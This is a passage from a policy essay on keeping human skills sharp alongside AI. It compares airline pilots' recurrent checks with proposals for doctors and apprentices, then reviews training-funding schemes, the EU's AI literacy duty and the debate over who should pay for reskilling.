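Licensing bodies could also help with reskilling by giving credit for skills people already have. For example, if a dosimetrist wants to become a medical physicist, the physicists' board could test what the dosimetrist knows and require courses only in what they still need to learn.

### What airline pilots must do

Aviation has gone furthest in requiring people to keep skills for work that machines mostly do. An American airline may use only captains who have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly. In the past six months, they must also have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, an unofficial copy of the rule. Pilots who miss recurrent training or a check become "unqualified", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, and must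 requalify.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration put more emphasis on hand-flying in this training. Its *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* also added recovery from stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft pitches or rolls in a way the pilot did not intend. Pilots must now practise flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. In the simulator study, that fault led 15 of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots to set off the stall warning.

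*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of aviation and medicine by clinicians and Lufthansa safety staff, puts the European Union's requirement for pilots at 48 simulator hours every three years. That adds about 2% to the hours of a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. Bauer's figures implied that radiologists would have to stay involved in 92% of their work to keep their skills. The comparison is rough, because pilots also practise on ordinary flights, but simulators clearly save a lot of time. An instructor can simulate an engine failure three times in a morning, while a pilot may never experience one in a whole career of real flights.

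Pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually take-off and landing. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular without legal force, the FAA urges airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals on everyday flights, and possibly entire flights. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of systems off, for instance using automatic thrust but not the autopilot or the display that shows them how to steer. The captain decides when this is safe, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

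The FAA also advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota could push a tired crew to switch off the autopilot in bad weather to get their hours in before the month ends. The advice suggests that the regulator, after decades of concern about manual flying skills, did not think anyone had established how much practice pilots need.

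### Who pays for the checks, and whether they work

Airlines generally pay for recurrent training. The rule on proficiency checks bars unchecked pilots from flying and airlines from using them, so airlines can't leave practice to the pilots. All American airlines bear the same cost, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping the checks. This largely solves Becker's problem of who pays for general skills, but only for people who already have the job. Many pilots pay for their first licence themselves.

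It is harder to say whether the checks work. Ong and colleagues point out that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, but aircraft, weather forecasting and automation itself improved over the same years. Airlines can't legally skip the checks, so there are no unchecked pilots for comparison. The simulator study gives mixed evidence. After years of checks, its pilots could still control the aircraft by hand but had trouble navigating and diagnosing faults.

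The checks themselves may be part of the reason. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so passing them may not show how skilled a pilot is in other situations. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also says accident reports show a pattern of hand-flying errors linked to weak cognitive skills in unusual situations. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from a safety group for the Americas, cites an industry survey in which a significant number of pilots said their manual skills had declined.

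Aviation therefore shows that an industry can require regular tests that take little working time. It provides much weaker evidence that these tests preserve the skills pilots need in an emergency.

### Could doctors copy it?

Ong and colleagues think medicine should borrow several of these rules. They want hospitals to consider setting a minimum amount of work without AI, regularly measuring how well doctors do that work, and running simulations in which the AI fails. Hospitals could also switch the AI off without warning to see whether staff can cope, and keep AI tools from trainees until they have basic competence. They observe that researchers constantly test AI systems but rarely test doctors who have passed their specialist exams. One exception is the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

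One proposal includes "manual proficiency quotas", which are close to what the FAA advises against. A hospital quota would probably do less harm, because a radiologist practicing alone on old scans endangers nobody. But the FAA's other reason for caution applies just as much to hospitals, since nobody knows whether a radiologist needs to read five scans a week or fifty to stay proficient. A hospital that sets a quota should therefore test its staff and adjust the number.

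Practising without AI is harder to justify on real patients. A pilot who hand-flies in clear weather has a colleague in the next seat and can turn the autopilot back on immediately. A doctor who works without an AI tool that helps find growths in the bowel may miss one. Doctors could avoid this by looking first without the AI and then again with it, or by practising on recorded cases. These methods suit specialties that work with images. Surgeons need simulators, and Ong and colleagues note that eye surgeons already run drills for one serious complication, though not on a regular schedule.

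Aviation's automation is also easier to supervise. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond them. A language model has no equivalent limits and can sound just as confident when it is wrong. A test of a doctor's ability to take over from AI would therefore have to include cases where the AI fails without warning.

A pilot's check covers one type of aircraft, and one regulator can set it for the whole country. A similar check would be harder to set for family doctors, because they deal with hundreds of conditions and responsibility for their competence is split between licensing boards, specialist societies and hospitals. A useful rule for doctors would have to start with a few skills in which errors are dangerous and easy to score.

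### What medical bodies have proposed

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 stop well short of aviation's rules. In November 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) decided to write model learning objectives on AI and offer doctors more courses on it, which is upskilling. In 2026 it opposed letting AI replace doctors' review when health insurers decide what to cover. That review protects patients only if the reviewing doctor can reach a sound decision without AI.

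The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, came closer in August 2026. It warned that over-reliance on AI could erode diagnostic and clinical skills, particularly among trainees, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). One of its four position statements calls on doctors to recommit to the core competencies of caring while learning new ones for AI. This covers both maintenance and upskilling, but none of the four statements specifies an amount of practice or a test.

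*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an editorial from the world federation for medical ultrasound calling for courses to preserve unaided scanning while adding AI literacy. The review found no direct evidence that sonographers have lost skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a survey in which lung specialists from ten countries broadly supported safeguards, though AI is still rare in their work and the survey measured opinions, not performance. Specialties that haven't yet adopted AI are well placed to run the first good study of deskilling, because they can measure everyone's unaided skill before introducing it.

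Most other licensed occupations could copy aviation only where there are cases with known answers. Tax accountants, insurance adjusters and electricians have plenty of these, but two good lawyers may reasonably disagree about how to advise a client. Professional bodies may also find it hard to drop a test when nobody needs the skill any more, because the test keeps newcomers out.

### Separate tests with and without AI

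Apprenticeships already end in an assessment, so they are a natural place to test unaided and AI-assisted work separately. British driving tests make a similar distinction. Someone who passes in an automatic car may drive only automatics, while someone who passes in a manual may drive both.

An apprentice adjuster's exam could begin with a set of claims to settle without AI. The examiner should ban the AI that makes the judgement but not every digital aid, since an apprentice with dyslexia who uses a spellchecker is still deciding the claim.

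The second part would test work with the system, and it needs enough wrong drafts to show who checks them carefully. If the system's drafts are right 95% of the time, two of 40 ordinary drafts would be wrong, and an apprentice who signs everything would score 38. A careful apprentice who catches three out of four wrong drafts and spoils one good draft in a hundred would score about 39, and one mark is too small a gap to tell the two apart. If the examiner plants errors so that ten of the 40 drafts are wrong, the gap grows to about seven marks.

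| Invented apprentice | Score with 2 wrong drafts in 40 | Score with 10 wrong drafts in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs every draft | 38 | 30 |
| Catches three in four errors | 39 | 37 |

Apprentices would be more suspicious in such an exam than at work, where errors are rare, so it would measure whether they can find mistakes, not whether they usually look for them. Employers would have to check that habit on the job.

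A certificate should report separately how well an apprentice works alone and with the AI system, because the two weaknesses call for different training. An apprentice who does well alone but badly with the system may need only a few hours of practice with it. One who does well with the system but badly alone needs months of practice on cases, and could work under supervision in the meantime. A single combined mark could hide poor unaided work. An outside examiner also matters, because an employer that wants productive staff quickly has little reason to fail someone whose assisted work looks fine.

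The two-part exam costs more to run, and the unaided part may exclude people who would have done the job well with AI. The profession should therefore limit the unaided part to the skills adjusters need to check the AI's work or take over from it, and review those skills as the systems improve.

### Paying for courses or paying for time

Most public money for adult learning pays for courses, but the larger cost is usually the wages learners give up. If the intake clerk leaves a job paying $22 an hour for 44 weeks of full-time study, the lost wages come to about $39,000. Most people could not afford to enrol with a grant that covers only the fees.

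| Scheme | Who pays | What it covers | What is known about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| British apprenticeship levy, from 2017 | Employers with a pay bill above £3 million, at 0.5% of the excess | Training and assessment, not wages | Apprenticeship starts fell by about a quarter in the first full year |
| SkillsFuture Credit, Singapore, from 2016 | Government | Course fees: S$500 from age 25, and S$4,000 more from age 40 since 2024 | Wide use, but little evidence on what the credit itself adds to earnings |
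| Transition study support, Sweden, from 2022 | Government | Up to 80% of lost pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study | Heavy demand, too recent for good estimates of earnings |
| Wage insurance, United States, lapsed | Government | Part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one | Faster return to work and higher total earnings |
| Apprenticeship subsidy, France | Government | Part of the employer's cost for each apprentice | Participation more than doubled to a million in five years |

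A training levy makes employers contribute to general skills, which reduces the advantage of poaching trained workers. But employers choose how to spend the money and tend to spend it on people they want to keep. In Britain, levy spending shifted towards older staff and higher qualifications, including management courses for people already in good jobs. Apprenticeship numbers fell partly because many firms had rushed to start apprentices before the new rules began, but the levy still did little for beginners or for people like the clerk.

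Singapore's training credit lets workers choose their own courses, including ones that prepare them for a job elsewhere. It is too small to replace wages, so the government added a monthly allowance in 2025 for people over 40 who study full-time. Training subsidies also attract fraud. In 2017 a criminal ring used false claims to obtain almost S$40 million.

Sweden comes closest to paying workers for the time they spend retraining. Even at the full 80% of wages, the clerk would lose about $8,000 over the 44 weeks, and better-paid workers would lose more because the benefit is capped. Unions and employers negotiated the scheme as part of a deal that also made dismissals easier, and taxpayers took on much of the cost of retraining. Applicants must have worked for about eight of the past 14 years, which rules out young people who never got a first job.

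France's subsidy is aimed at those people. The number of apprentices rose from half a million to a million, and Work Shift reports that most of the growth came within higher education. It also reports that Lipson considers apprenticeships one of the safest bets but warns that governments may pay for training that employers would have provided anyway. The rise doesn't show how many of the additional places the subsidy created.

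Wage insurance has relatively strong evidence behind it because American workers qualified for it at 50, so researchers could compare people just above and below that age. But it doesn't teach new skills or pay for courses or study time.

These schemes reward people for learning something new, so none is designed to pay for maintaining existing skills. A levy could also cover practice, but firms would be tempted to claim ordinary work as practice. Paying only after an outside examiner has tested the staff would limit this. Where failure could kill people, a rule like aviation's is simpler than a subsidy.

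### American spending

The United States spends about 0.1% of its GDP on labour-market programmes, second to last in the OECD, according to Lipson, as reported by Frueh. That is roughly $30 billion a year for both training and help with finding jobs. Doubling it would pay for about 2.3 million more courses a year at average cost and, going by the randomised trials, put perhaps 45,000 to 70,000 more people in work. Extra money is therefore worthwhile mainly if it goes to the better programmes.

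Will Raderman's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, published by the Niskanen Center, proposes higher unemployment benefits and a range of short and long courses. His main worry is that funding will get stuck, so he wants it to be able to move when one kind of course fails. He doubts that apprenticeships suit every job change, since they are expensive and a shorter credential is sometimes enough. Moving money sensibly takes better data, though. In most US states, the wage records used to judge programmes don't include job titles, so officials can't tell from them whether a retrained clerk has left clerical work.

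Federal policy favours short courses and AI literacy. Since July 2026 Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, have also covered some courses of 8 to 14 weeks if at least 70% of students finish and 70% find work. Those thresholds protect students from useless courses, but they also reward colleges for admitting people who would have found work anyway. In August 2026 Lipson told Work Shift that expanding apprenticeships probably requires new federal legislation. Private donors are moving faster. RAISE US, a new organisation that works on the AI transition, has raised more than $500 million, about as much as the government spends on WIOA training vouchers in a year.

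### The European duty to teach AI literacy

No federal law in the United States requires employers in general to teach their staff about AI. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025) cites a study in which 82% of workers said their organisation had offered no training in AI tools. The European Union does impose such a duty on employers, but weakened it in 2026.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since late July, replaced this requirement. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Earlier guidance, including the Digital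 Skills & Jobs Platform's brief on generative AI, still describes the old duty.

Lawmakers made the change because they thought a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and had data showing that it burdened smaller ones in particular. The European Commission and member states must now help companies comply, partly by publishing practical examples. National market surveillance authorities were responsible for enforcing the original article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

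The weaker wording probably hurts workers less than it seems. The trials of doctors with AI training showed that knowing about AI doesn't make people reliable at catching its errors, so guaranteeing a level of AI literacy would have done little to protect them. The larger gap is that Article 4 has only ever covered people who operate AI systems, and only their knowledge of those systems. An insurer could comply by teaching its adjusters how the drafts go wrong, without checking whether they can still settle a claim on their own, and the article wouldn't require it to do anything for the displaced clerk.

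The Act's rules on high-risk systems will require somewhat more once they apply. Companies that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. If regulators read "competence" to include the ability to make the decision without AI, the requirement could become Europe's nearest equivalent to the pilots' checks.

### Whose responsibility is it to keep up?

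Critics object that talk of reskilling burdens workers with the consequences of their employers' choices. In August 2025, Hanna, Park and Song criticized the White House's AI Action Plan, which promised to expand AI literacy and rapidly retrain workers, in *Don't Be Fooled By Trump's Plan To 'Upskill' Workers*. They argue that the word "upskilling" presents changes at work as inevitable and puts workers "at fault for 'not keeping up'". In their view, companies cut staff to save money and impress investors, then load the remaining work onto those who stay.

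Hanna and colleagues also note that many politicians, unions and technology companies talk this way. An American teachers' union, for example, announced a $23 million academy for AI instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies that sell the tools are helping to decide what teachers learn about them. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey in which American professors reported that required courses can add to their workload. The researchers want workers themselves to decide which tools come into their workplace.

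Part of this argument is now out of date. Hanna and colleagues wrote that AI could not do people's jobs well enough, and cited a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI assistants from early 2025. AI now diagnoses ear conditions from pictures better than professors do, and much less capable assistants had already raised output at a support desk by 15%.

However, the objection also applies if AI works, and is arguably stronger in that case. The insurer chose to automate intake, chose when to tell the clerk, and keeps the money it saves. If the clerk then spends evenings on a payroll course that leads to another automated job, the insurer's decision has harmed the clerk twice. The same can happen with skill maintenance, if the insurer sets targets that leave the veteran adjuster no time to practise and a licensing body then holds the adjuster responsible for being out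 of practice.

Supporters of training reply that workers need new skills whoever is to blame. Refusing to train the clerk won't bring the intake job back, and some programmes have raised participants' earnings for years. Lipson argues in Work Shift that governments should act before anyone knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, because better links between education and work are worth having anyway. She accepts that training can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. The Digital Skills & Jobs Platform's brief, which firmly supports upskilling, describes the pressure to keep up as a structural problem, not a personal failure.

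The reply is right that people should get training, and the objection is right about who should pay for it. The Las Vegas hotel contracts combine training with notice and severance pay, which shows that the two positions are compatible. The important question is who bears the loss if a course does not help the worker. With a personal credit for fees, the worker loses the hours spent on the course. With Swedish study support, taxpayers bear much of the loss, and when an employer trains someone in paid time, the employer does. An employer that has to pay for the clerk's retraining also has a reason to consider that cost before deciding to automate the job.
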